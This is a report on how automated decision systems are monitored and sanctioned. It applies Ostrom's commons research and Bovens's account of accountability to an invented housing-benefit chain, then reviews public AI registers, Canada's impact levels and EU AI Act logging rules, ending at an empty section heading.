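# Monitoring and sanctioning mechanisms for automated decision systems

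## Automated decision systems, commons and overlapping authorities

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or transactions. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, ride-hailing platforms to suspend drivers, public agencies to set benefits, and trading firms to buy and sell. The organisation that builds or supplies a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions is its operator ("deployer" in European Union law). Monitoring and sanctioning mechanisms are arrangements for watching what a system does, establishing that a rule has been broken, and penalising the responsible party. Their basic parts are much older than software. Fishing villages and irrigation associations have long watched their members, punished offenders and settled quarrels over who took too much. Political scientists who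 study these communities have developed a body of theory about rules that people keep.

The words "largely determines" matter because the organisation that signs a decision is often not the one whose software produced it, and a definition based only on who signs would miss that software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to banks, which formally make the decision. The court that referred a dispute about SCHUFA to the Court of Justice of the European Union considered that it is "ultimately the score" that settles whether and how the bank contracts with the applicant, in a passage quoted by GRC World Forums, a compliance publication.

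### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian case shows how even a small decision can involve more than one organisation. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost ten euros a month, saying her credit standing was insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating business.

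The customer took legal action, and SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had infringed EU data protection law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company still disclosed nothing more and pointed to the data it had already released. Those data showed very good creditworthiness, the news site heise online reported in *ECJ*. She therefore still had no explanation of why she had been refused for poor credit when her file showed good credit.

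This was a distributed decision, meaning that its outcome depended on steps taken by several systems, people or organisations. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that this explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. But even a full explanation of the score would leave out how high a score the phone company, a separate firm, required for a ten-euro contract, and why.

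### An invented housing-benefit scheme

Two organisations make a short chain. The following longer one is invented, and it recurs in later sections. A city pays housing benefit to tenants and makes 10,000 decisions a month to grant, change or refuse it. Four parties take part:

- A data supplier matches each tenant with income and tenancy records and sends the result to the city.
- A software vendor provides the program that turns those records into a recommended payment.
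- The city housing office sets the thresholds and sends the letters. Its staff open only the files that the program flags.
- An appeals contractor, a private firm, re-examines a case when a tenant objects.

The vendor is the provider here and the housing office is the operator. Suppose the data supplier merges the records of two women who share a name and a date of birth, and one of them loses 200 euros a month. All four parties can truthfully defend what they did. The supplier can reply that its contract tolerates a certain rate of false matches, and the vendor can reply that the program calculated correctly from the records it received. The housing office can reply that it followed the recommendation, and the appeals contractor can reply that it confirmed that the letter agreed with the file. If one decision in a hundred went wrong in a similar way, 100 households a month would receive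 a wrong letter.

Any of the four could have caught the error with one more check. The supplier could have compared addresses, or the contractor could have asked for the original records. But whoever adds the check pays for all of it, while the tenant bears most of the harm if it is left out, and the party that saved the money bears only part. Ecologists and economists have found the same incentives in pastures and fisheries.

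### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that is depleted by use. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are standard examples. The risk of overuse comes from the two properties together. It is hard to stop anyone from using a weather forecast, but using it leaves no less for others. Bread is used up when someone eats it, but a baker can easily keep people from taking it.

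In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal to his herd receives all the proceeds from it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. Because the sum is positive, he adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way.

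Hardin did not specify what fraction of the damage each herdsman bears. If ten herdsmen share it equally, on a pasture so crowded that one more animal destroys grass worth 5, the animal's owner gains 1 and bears 0.5 of the damage, for a net gain of 0.5. The group as a whole has a net loss of 4. In general, with N herdsmen and damage c per animal, adding an animal benefits its owner when c is less than N and harms the group when c is more than 1. When c is between 1 and N, herdsmen who correctly calculate their own interests make the group poorer. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

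Hardin also applied the argument in reverse to pollution, where people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner puts waste into a river, and the owner's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of treating the waste. The housing-benefit chain resembles the river more than the pasture, since a careless supplier puts bad records into a process that others depend on. Hardin recommended private property, or something close to it, for things that people can fence, and coercive laws or taxes for air and water. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, and his general formula was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected, as with parking meters backed by fines.

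Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, disputed how generally Hardin's tragedy of the commons applies. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom and colleagues (1999) acknowledged that tragedies had occurred, but argued that people have organised themselves for thousands of years to manage common-pool resources and have often devised institutions that last. Real users frequently talk to one another and change the rules, which the herdsmen in Hardin's model never do.

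In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) judged from the critical literature that the most serious mistake in his original essay was omitting the word "unmanaged". With that word added, ruin is inevitable only where nobody manages the commons. The two forms of management Hardin then named were socialism and private enterprise, whereas Ostrom studied a third, in which users make and enforce their own rules. Both accepted that somebody has to restrain overusers, but they disagreed about who can do it.

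Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* set out eight design principles, meaning features that long-lasting institutions tend to share. *Ostrom Design Principles*, from the Ostrom Workshop, a research centre at Indiana University, calls them "best practices" and adds that failed cases usually lack them, a claim not assessed here. The list below condenses *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on the book. The four principles in bold apply most directly to automated decisions.

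1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. Benefits in proportion to costs: what users may take fits local conditions and what they must contribute.
3. Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. **Accountable monitors**: those who check the resource and its users answer at least partly to the users, or are users themselves.
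5. **Graduated sanctions**: penalties vary with the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. **Cheap conflict resolution**: users and officials can quickly get a dispute heard, locally and at low cost.
7. The right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested organisation**: where the resource is part of a larger system, people monitor, enforce and settle disputes in several layers.

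The comparison with automated decisions is weak in one respect. In a village fishery, largely the same people break the rules, monitor compliance and suffer the harm, whereas in the housing-benefit scheme four organisations act and the tenants suffer. The scheme gives tenants no say in its rules, so the third principle is not met. The fourth has to be adapted, because a monitor who answers only to the "users" of the software would answer to the housing office, whose own conduct also needs monitoring. The monitor has to answer to the tenants too, or to a body that acts for them.

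### Many authorities at once

Nested organisation requires more than one authority, which many people regard as a defect in itself. In the mid-twentieth century, reformers argued that American metropolitan areas, with their overlapping cities, counties and special districts, had too many governments and not enough government. They wanted to merge the small units into one large one, nicknamed "Gargantua". Vincent Ostrom (Elinor Ostrom's husband), Tiebout and Warren thought this diagnosis premature. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), they proposed that such an area might be a "polycentric political system".

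An essay that Vincent Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991) defines a political system as polycentric when it has many decision-making centres that are "formally independent" of each other. Whether the centres actually act independently is a question of fact in each case. They form a system only to the extent that they take each other into account by competing, by contracting and cooperating, or by using some mechanism to resolve their conflicts. A dozen regulators that ignore one another would therefore not form a system. Aligica and Tarko's definition in *Polycentricity* similarly requires decision centres with limited and autonomous prerogatives to operate under an overarching set of rules.

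The 1961 authors had governments in mind. A decade later, in an essay also called *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom noted that they had used "political" as a synonym for "government". Private auditors and industry bodies also oversee software, so this report defines polycentric governance slightly more widely, as rule-making and enforcement by several centres of authority that are partly independent and overlap.

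The 1961 essay also distinguishes provision from production. A city can provide mosquito control by hiring a private firm to do the spraying. According to the essay, the city can hold the firm to account if it can specify the performance it wants by some measurable index, and contracting out is riskier if it can't. A housing office that buys a decision program is in the same position, and the correctness of decisions is much harder to measure than the results of many municipal contracts.

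An authority's boundaries may also exclude part of the problem or some of the people affected. Pasadena could not control its severe smog because the polluted air extended far beyond the city limits, so southern California set up county air pollution districts. The essay also describes a city that discharges its sewage below its own boundary, where the people affected may have no voice in the decision. An authority over automated decisions can have the same defect. A city council that can question the housing office but has no power over a data supplier in another country can oversee only part of the decision.

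### What it means to hold someone to account

Giving several authorities power over a system does not by itself make anyone accountable. People use "accountability" loosely, often just as praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it narrowly as a relation between two parties. One of them, the actor, must explain what it did and give its reasons. The other, the forum, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences.

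Bovens's definition excludes several things that are often treated as accountability. If the vendor publishes a description of its program on a website, that is transparency, which may help a forum later, but no particular forum has yet examined anything. If the housing office orders the vendor to change a setting, that is control, and nobody has had to justify anything. Consulting tenants before the purchase is participation, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct.

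Scholars have disagreed about the last element, and some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens held that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. But he wrote "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries secure redress without the power to punish. The consequences may also come from another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

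In this scheme the actor is a person or an organisation, not a program, so someone has to answer for the program. The housing-benefit chain has four candidates. It also has several forums: the city council, the courts, a public auditor and perhaps a tenants' association. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes, since each forum wants different information and applies different criteria. The reverse problem, many hands, is that it is hard to blame anyone when many have contributed.

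### Monitoring, audits and records

A forum has to establish the facts before it can judge them. The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who puts establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility at the start of what accountability involves. The chapter adds that monitoring can run alongside the conduct, while accountability basically comes afterwards. Something therefore has to preserve the facts until then, and four terms that people often use interchangeably need to be distinguished.

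Monitoring is continuing observation of a system's behaviour while it is in use. In the housing office, an official who checks every morning how many tenants in each district received a refusal the day before is monitoring. An audit is a bounded examination of a system against stated criteria, by someone who reports a finding. For example, an outside examiner might draw 400 of last year's decisions, compare them with the benefit regulations and report how many were wrong. Writers on the commons do not always distinguish the two (the table of design principles has monitors who "actively audit"), but the distinction matters for software because an audit in March cannot detect a faulty update made in April. The morning count may reveal the faulty update but still miss an error that has been there since the first day, because such an error does not change the count.

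A log is any stored sequence of entries about what a system did. The vendor's server may write a line for every calculation, and those lines are a log even if only the vendor can read them and it can delete any of them at will. An auditable record is a log that lets an outsider check who did what, in what order, and whether entries are missing or altered. The housing-benefit scheme could easily have four logs and no auditable record. The supplier files its entries by person, the vendor by calculation, the housing office by letter and the contractor by complaint. Unless something links those entries, an investigator with all four logs could not trace one tenant through them.

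An outsider reconstructing the case of the tenant who lost 200 euros would have to show that the supplier merged two people's records and when it did so, what payment the program then recommended, which threshold the housing office had set, and what the contractor looked at on appeal. A forum judging the case would have to put those facts to each of the four parties, hear their reasons, and be able to impose consequences based on their answers. The question is whether monitoring, audits, sanctions and overlapping authorities together produce a record good enough to both reconstruct and judge the case.

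## What commons research found about monitoring and sanctions

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) analysed long-lasting systems for sharing resources such as pastures and canals. In these systems, the users or people they hired watched for violations, which often took little effort, and fines for first offences were low. Later researchers compared larger sets of cases and ran laboratory games. Whether these findings apply to automated decisions depends mostly on who can see a violation and who can respond to it.

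### Cows, canals and small fines

Törbel is a Swiss village of about 600 people whose cattle graze a shared alpine meadow in summer. A rule written down in 1517 forbids citizens from sending up more cows than they can feed over the winter. A local official fines anyone who exceeds this quota and keeps half of each fine. The official has little searching to do because each family's cows are counted as soon as they go up. The count determines how much cheese the family receives at the annual distribution, so a family that hid a cow to evade the quota would presumably lose that cow's share.

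In Valencia, where farmers have run shared canals for at least 550 years, water usually passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he misses his turn. The next farmer therefore waits near his own gate and can easily watch the one ahead of him. Ostrom called this kind of monitoring a by-product of using the canal. It takes little extra effort because the farmer best placed to see a violation is also the one who would lose water by it.

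The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol. The ditch-riders answer to an elected official, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal and can lose his job if he allocates the water unfairly. On Thursdays the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside the cathedral. They question the parties without lawyers and decide at once, and the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. The court records its final decisions but not its proceedings. That may be enough for neighbours who attended, but an outsider a year later could not reconstruct why the court had fined someone.

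The books of Castellón, a nearby irrigation area with similar institutions, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules authorised high fines, but officials usually charged a few pennies at most, and adjusted the amount to the seriousness of the offence and probably to what the offender could pay.

Ostrom estimated how often irrigators broke the rules. About 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 thefts out of those 25,000 chances, a rate of 0.8%. But this figure covers only the thefts that somebody caught. Ostrom considered the compliance remarkable even if the true rate was four times as high, which amounts to assuming that the guards caught at least one theft in four. The actual detection rate is unknown. If it was 5%, there were 4,000 thefts and the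 true rate was 16%.

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three Japanese villages that made detection easy in another way, by opening their common mountain land only on specified days. Anyone found there at other times was breaking the rule. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled daily on horseback in pairs. A detective could settle an occasional offence by demanding cash and sake for himself. The village also kept the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay to get back his tools and horse. The heaviest penalties were ostracism and banishment.

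Detectives used their judgement when enforcing the rules. One came upon thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land because they believed the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. They had to donate to the village school instead of handing over the usual sake. In one village during the depression of the 1930s, witnesses kept quiet about widespread theft because they knew their neighbours were desperate and expected the theft to be temporary. This leniency depended on knowing the offenders and their reasons, and someone reading a vendor's log usually knows neither.

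### Why anyone takes the trouble

Theorists had long doubted that people would police each other. Whoever punishes an offender bears the whole burden in time and bad feeling, while everybody shares the benefit. Each person therefore has a reason to leave enforcement to others, just as each herder on Hardin's pasture has a reason to add more animals. Ostrom answered that in the commons that lasted, the burden on the enforcer was lighter than theorists assumed, the private benefit was greater, or both.

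Rules such as the Valencian rotation make monitoring easier, and guards benefit by keeping part of the fines and gaining standing in the village. People who monitor also learn how many others are obeying, which is useful to those willing to keep the rules as long as most others do. The political scientist Margaret Levi called such compliance "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to comply but know that those who don't may face coercion.

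This also explains how a fine of a few pennies can work. An irrigator who is caught learns that the guards are watching and would probably catch his neighbours too, so he has less reason to fear that he is obeying the rules while others cheat. His reputation suffers as well. A heavy fine for one lapse in a dry year might make him resentful and less willing to cooperate later. If he keeps offending, the others have reason to raise the penalty, because his offences could make them less willing to comply.

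The explanation fits the cases, but Ostrom chose them because they had lasted. Institutions that collapsed may also have had accountable guards and small fines, so the surviving cases alone cannot show that these features made institutions last. Ostrom's book includes failures in a later chapter, and other researchers have since assembled a larger comparison.

### Seventy-seven cases compared

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies of forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures. They drew 77 cases from the detailed ones and recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each design principle was present. They counted a case as supporting a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if it was absent and management failed. The table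 gives their counts for the four conditions closest to monitoring and sanctions.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |

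Ten communities failed despite having monitors, but only one failed where the monitors answered to the users. Such accountability had the strongest association with success of any principle in the review, which suggests that whom the monitors work for matters more than whether there are any. The evidence for graduated sanctions is much weaker, and the comparison doesn't show whether rising penalties work better than flat ones, which would take a different kind of test.

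There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. Many studies did not mention every principle, so the totals differ from row to row, and only ten cases had unaccountable monitors. The reviewers, who worked at Ostrom's university, followed each original author's judgement where it differed from theirs. An author who knows that a fishery thrived may also be more likely to call its wardens accountable.

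The direction of causation is also uncertain. Cox and colleagues cite two statistical studies, one of forests in the Indian Himalaya and one of 48 irrigation systems, in which guards were associated with better forests or more cooperation. But Agrawal and Chhatre compared 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards when the forest is already in trouble. Comparisons of automated systems could easily be misleading for the same reason, since an agency that has just had a scandal is likely to have more monitors than one that hasn't.

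Two forests in Nepal make a more informative comparison because both had guards. In one, every household helped pay the guards, and the users supervised them. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. These are only two forests, and they differed in other ways, including that the second had a harvesting ban that ignored local custom. Still, the difference in supervision fits the pattern in the larger table.

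A formal rule may also have little effect unless it is enforced. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, three forest communities all had graduated sanctions in their formal rules, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. *Past management affects success of current joint forestry management institutions in Tajikistan*, a study of forest tenants, therefore checked the official documents against a survey of practice. It concluded that the scheme had graduated sanctions, only partly met the monitoring principle, and had no conflict resolution. An operator's written oversight policy also needs to be checked against what the operator does in practice.

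Some scholars doubt that sanctions are always necessary. Frances Cleaver, who studied water management in a district of western Zimbabwe, found that people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus rather than impose sanctions. The village that seemed best at managing water together also had savings clubs, church groups and frequent parties. People with so many ties have ways of influencing each other, besides sanctions, that organisations linked only by a procurement contract mostly lack.

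### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Experimenters can let some groups punish their members and not others. This avoids a problem with comparing villages, which may hire guards because things are already going badly. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only punish, and groups that could talk once and then punish repeatedly. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the design and gives results from this line of experiments.

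Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put tokens into an activity with a fixed return or into a shared one, where the return per token fell as the group put more in. The group earned most if it invested 36 tokens in the shared activity. But if each player considered only his own earnings, the stable outcome was 8 tokens each, or 64 in all. Because the shared return was a quadratic function, a group that invested X tokens obtained this fraction of the greatest possible gain:

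1 − ((X − 36) / 36)²

The fraction is 1 at 36 tokens, about 0.39 at 64, and 0 at 72, where no gain is left. The experimenters expressed this fraction as a percentage and called it the net yield. The groups in the table had 25 tokens per player, more than enough to overuse the resource.

| What the players could do | Net yield | Net yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | no fines |
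| Talk once | 55% | no fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | no fines |
| Punish, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then punish under an imposed system | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then punish under a system they voted for | 93% | 90% |

Players who could punish but not talk ended up worse off than players who could do neither. A player paid a fee to fine another, and the experimenters deducted both the fee and the fine from the players' earnings. The fines reduced overuse, but they cost more than they saved. Players mostly fined heavy investors, but they also seemed to enjoy fining people they suspected of having fined them. They could not explain a fine or agree on what deserved one, so punishment could turn into a feud.

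The 9% probably overstates the cost of such a system to a village, because a fine in the game disappears from the group, while in Törbel half of it goes to the official who does the monitoring. But in both settings, punishing people takes time and causes bad feeling.

Talking seems to have helped because players needed each other's promises and a chance to reproach the group when someone broke them. In one variation, the experimenter simply told players which joint strategy would earn the most. That changed their behaviour in the next round but had no further effect. By analogy, a regulator that publishes a standard for automated decisions has not yet got the operators to commit to it in front of one another.

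The 90% in the last row describes groups that had chosen to adopt sanctions. Perhaps cooperative people vote for sanctions and would have done fairly well without them. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, grouped players by how cooperative they had been in an earlier game. When the experimenters imposed rules, monitoring and high punishments, even the uncooperative groups generally complied. When the institution was left to a vote, the uncooperative groups did not solve the cooperation problem. Self-government may therefore work best for groups that are already cooperative, and an industry full of careless operators is unlikely to vote for an effective system of fines.

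However, Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, found that a voluntary system for sharing information could lead players to take less from a common resource than a mandatory one. The study tested disclosure, not fines, so the two results are compatible. A regulator might have to impose penalties and still benefit from letting operators disclose more than the minimum.

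### What an automated decision has in common with a pasture

The farmers of Valencia all depend on the same water, which any of them could steal. It is less clear what the tenants in the housing-benefit scheme share with the housing office. Correctness is not a common-pool resource, because a correct decision for one tenant does not use up anything another tenant needs.

Parts of the process are closer to a commons. Suppose the appeals contractor can re-examine 60 cases a month. If 100 households receive a wrong letter and all object, 40 have to wait, and each further error lengthens the queue for everyone. A supplier that saves money on matching then uses up the reviewers' time at no cost to itself. Shared tenancy records can deteriorate similarly if several agencies add to them and nobody pays for corrections.

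Even so, tenants are not the ones who deplete these resources. This undermines the bargain Ostrom's explanation relies on, in which each person follows the rules as long as the others do. A tenant cannot fine the housing office or threaten it with comparable misconduct, and can rarely embarrass it. Mutual restraint is more plausible between the supplier and the vendor, between trading firms whose programs use the same market, or among Wikipedia editors, who govern the software that edits their shared pages.

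Tenants also see much less than irrigators. A farmer waiting at his gate can watch the person who might take his water, but a tenant sees only a letter. Suppose a tenants' association has 50 members who each received a decision this month, and one decision in a hundred is wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that no member received a wrong letter is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. The association would then have no errors to complain about, even if 100 households across the city had been wronged that month. Members who did receive a wrong letter might not recognise it as wrong, and the housing office could change a threshold without anyone outside noticing.

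The speed of automated systems affects how sanctions should work. The irrigators of Castellón had about 25,000 chances to steal water in a year, each a separate temptation for one person. The housing program makes 25,000 decisions in two and a half months, and a single setting can govern all of them. A court that met weekly, as in Valencia, would face some 2,300 new decisions at each session, about 23 of them wrong. A mild warning makes sense for a first offence that is a single theft, but the first offence anyone detects in software may already have harmed thousands of people. The penalty can still start low, but someone needs the power to stop the program at once, separate from the power to punish.

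The problem is worse if the vendor sells the same faulty program to thirty cities. But copying also helps the monitor, because an examiner who finds a fault in one city's copy has good reason to expect it wherever the same version runs with the same settings. A village guard could not conclude from one greedy herdsman that the others were greedy too.

The lesson about making monitoring easy seems to carry over best. Törbel's count is reliable because the same number limits a family's cows and determines how much cheese it gets, so a family gains nothing by understating it. The housing office could look for similar arrangements, such as paying the supplier only for matches in which the name, date of birth and address all agree. The supplier's invoice would then show how many records it had checked properly. The supplier could still invent agreements to get paid, so someone would have to test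 a few matches, but that is much less work than checking them all.

### Recent attempts to apply the principles to AI

The most systematic attempt so far to apply Ostrom's eight principles to AI is *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). It divides what AI is built from into five layers (data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy) and crosses them with the principles to make a grid of forty cells in which to place institutions such as data cooperatives and public computing centres. The layers do not include decisions about people.

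Garrido-Merchán argues that each layer counts as a commons. Energy and computing power clearly qualify, since what one user consumes is unavailable to another. Copying a dataset takes nothing away from anyone, but Garrido-Merchán argues that documenting it, hosting it and managing consent use up labour and infrastructure. That is reasonable, but it is a loose test, because almost anything that needs upkeep would pass, including a privately owned program.

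Garrido-Merchán covers monitoring in less depth, stating in one sentence that it corresponds to the transparency and auditability of data, models and energy use. A later example is model cards, which are documents that record a model's intended use, training data and known limits. But Ostrom's monitors are accountable to users, which a document cannot be, and publishing one is only transparency in Bovens's sense. The paper does not argue for the correspondence, although accountability to users is the feature with the strongest support in the field evidence.

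Garrido-Merchán restates the principle of graduated sanctions and reports that AI institutions have little to match it. For example, hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patient records, but if one of them contributes corrupted updates, the others can only expel it. The paper rates how developed each cell of the grid is and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". It also concludes that institutions covering several layers are the durable ones. That claim is a prediction, because its main example is BLOOM, an openly built language model from 2022, whereas Törbel's grazing rule is five centuries old.

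Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, starts from the company. The problem is how a firm can make its semi-autonomous agents, human and software, serve the firm's objectives. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators", meaning institutional mechanisms that change how agents interact so that cooperation becomes more likely. The formal core is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, here in its simplest form:

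average fitness × change in average performance = covariance of fitness and performance between groups + average covariance within groups

Fitness here means roughly how much a group or agent expands its influence. Average performance rises if better-performing teams grow, or if better performers gain influence inside their teams. Harré adds separate terms for people, AI agents and the interaction between them.

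Harré points out that the equation consists only of covariances and involves no assumptions about causes. Researchers could use it to describe faster growth among firms that use graduated sanctions, but not to show that the sanctions caused it. Harré also works through graduated sanctions in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating, so that mapping is argued, at least within a model. Calling the principles alignment operators, however, is a matter of definition. A housing office could still wrong its tenants even if its program perfectly served the office's objectives, such as closing files quickly.

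Neither paper deals mainly with people who are subject to a decision and have no power over those who make it. Research on how governments can support self-government comes closer. *The State-reinforced self-governance framework* (DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah, 2025) describes how a state can authorise, require, fund and supervise cooperation among the people affected, and how it can use the same powers to obstruct it. Earlier work behind the framework covered six river basins in the United States. In each, a failure to adapt coincided with gaps in the authority, responsibility or resources that the law gave the people concerned.

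Tenants in the housing-benefit scheme face all three gaps. To do what Valencia's farmers do with their ditch-riders, a tenants' association would need a legal right to examine a sample of decisions across the city, money to hire someone who can read them, and a way to trigger a penalty that the housing office cannot block.

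## Monitoring automated decisions in operation

Monitoring an automated decision system takes five steps: finding out that the system exists, recording what it does, computing indicators from the records, taking complaints and incident reports, and passing the findings to someone who can change or stop the system. A tenants' association, for example, cannot examine a sample of decisions until it knows that a program is making them. At each step, the information usually comes from the organisation being monitored.

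### Registers and what they miss

New York City's Local Law 35 requires each agency to report the algorithmic tools it used in the previous year. A tool counts only if it uses machine learning or similar data analysis, helps make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 58 agencies took part for 2025, and 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier. The other 39 agencies, including the Department of Buildings and the Housing Authority, reported none.

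Some of these zeros may well be right, but a reader can't tell which. In 2023 The Forum, a local newspaper, covered the New York State Comptroller's first audit of New York City's use of AI. The Department of Buildings let façade inspectors use AI tools to look for defects without requiring them to report it, so the department probably could not have listed those tools.

Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's follow-up audit, published on 27 August 2026, found that the city still had no complete inventory. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a recurring concern in the audit was that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reported that there was also still no consensus on what counts as AI. An agency can therefore leave out a tool without lying, by reading the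 definition narrowly. This also makes the rise to 86 tools hard to interpret, because agencies may have acquired more software or merely reported more of what they had.

New York State's first inventory of its own AI use is even shorter. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported a total of 19 programs. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The State Police were not in the inventory, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another agency listed. The director of the state's technology office guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be".

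Those contract records suggest that comparing the inventory with invoices would be a better check. An agency may prefer to leave an awkward program off a list, but it can't easily keep the program out of its accounts and still pay the vendor. The comparison would have caught the State Police's omission. It would miss free tools, software contractors bring with them, and programs agencies write themselves, such as several the city's child welfare agency lists without a vendor.

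Even when an agency reports honestly, its entry is published late and omits a lot. Local Law 35, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, sets a deadline of 31 March for reporting the previous year's tools, so a program that starts in January can run for almost fifteen months before it is reported. The child welfare agency uses one model to choose which 3,000 of about 50,000 investigations a year receive an extra quality review. The model's entry gives the size of the test set, 205,241 cases, but not how often the predictions were right.

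The European Union's AI Act will require providers to register high-risk systems in a public database. A provider that decides its system qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk rules must still register it, in a simpler form. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), authorities should also be able to request the provider's reasoning. Registration lets regulators see who has claimed the exemption, but it does not help them find providers that register nothing.

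### Four levels of oversight in Canada

Some systems on a register deserve much closer attention than others. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board for federal departments in 2019, ties oversight to the harm that decisions could do. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The answers produce a percentage score that places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale.

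| Level | Expected impact | Expert review before launch | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one outside source | The system may decide |
| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | At least one outside source | A person must decide |
| IV | Very high, permanent | At least two outside sources | A person must decide |

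Departments have to monitor outcomes on a schedule at every level. If the directive applied to the housing-benefit scheme and put it at level III, the office would be in breach because its staff open only the files that the program flags.

Departments score themselves, however, and one that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions deducts 15% from its impact score. A system that scored 58% would drop to 49.3%, which moves it from level III to level II and removes the requirement for a human decision. Good precautions may deserve some credit, but this deduction could remove the person who would notice when they fail. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can dispute them.

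### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the times of use and the people who verified a match. Providers of benefit software largely choose what to record.

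Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the operator must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefit decision. If a tenant loses 200 euros a month from January and works out why in August, the January entries may already have been deleted.

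The logs may also cover too little of the process. The supplier's record matching and the contractor's appeals could take place outside the high-risk system. The payment program might fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Such a program could send 100 wrong letters a month without anyone having a logging duty under Article 12. A duty to keep a log also does not by itself prevent anyone from altering it.

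Operators and providers do not have to comply with these three articles yet. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and public benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

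The law firm points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains the articles on logs. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents, are in Chapter IX and so keep the original date of 2 August 2026. These two articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the test for which systems are high-risk is itself in Chapter III. Once the logging duties apply, a provider or operator that fails to keep logs risks a fine.

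### From indicators to someone who can act

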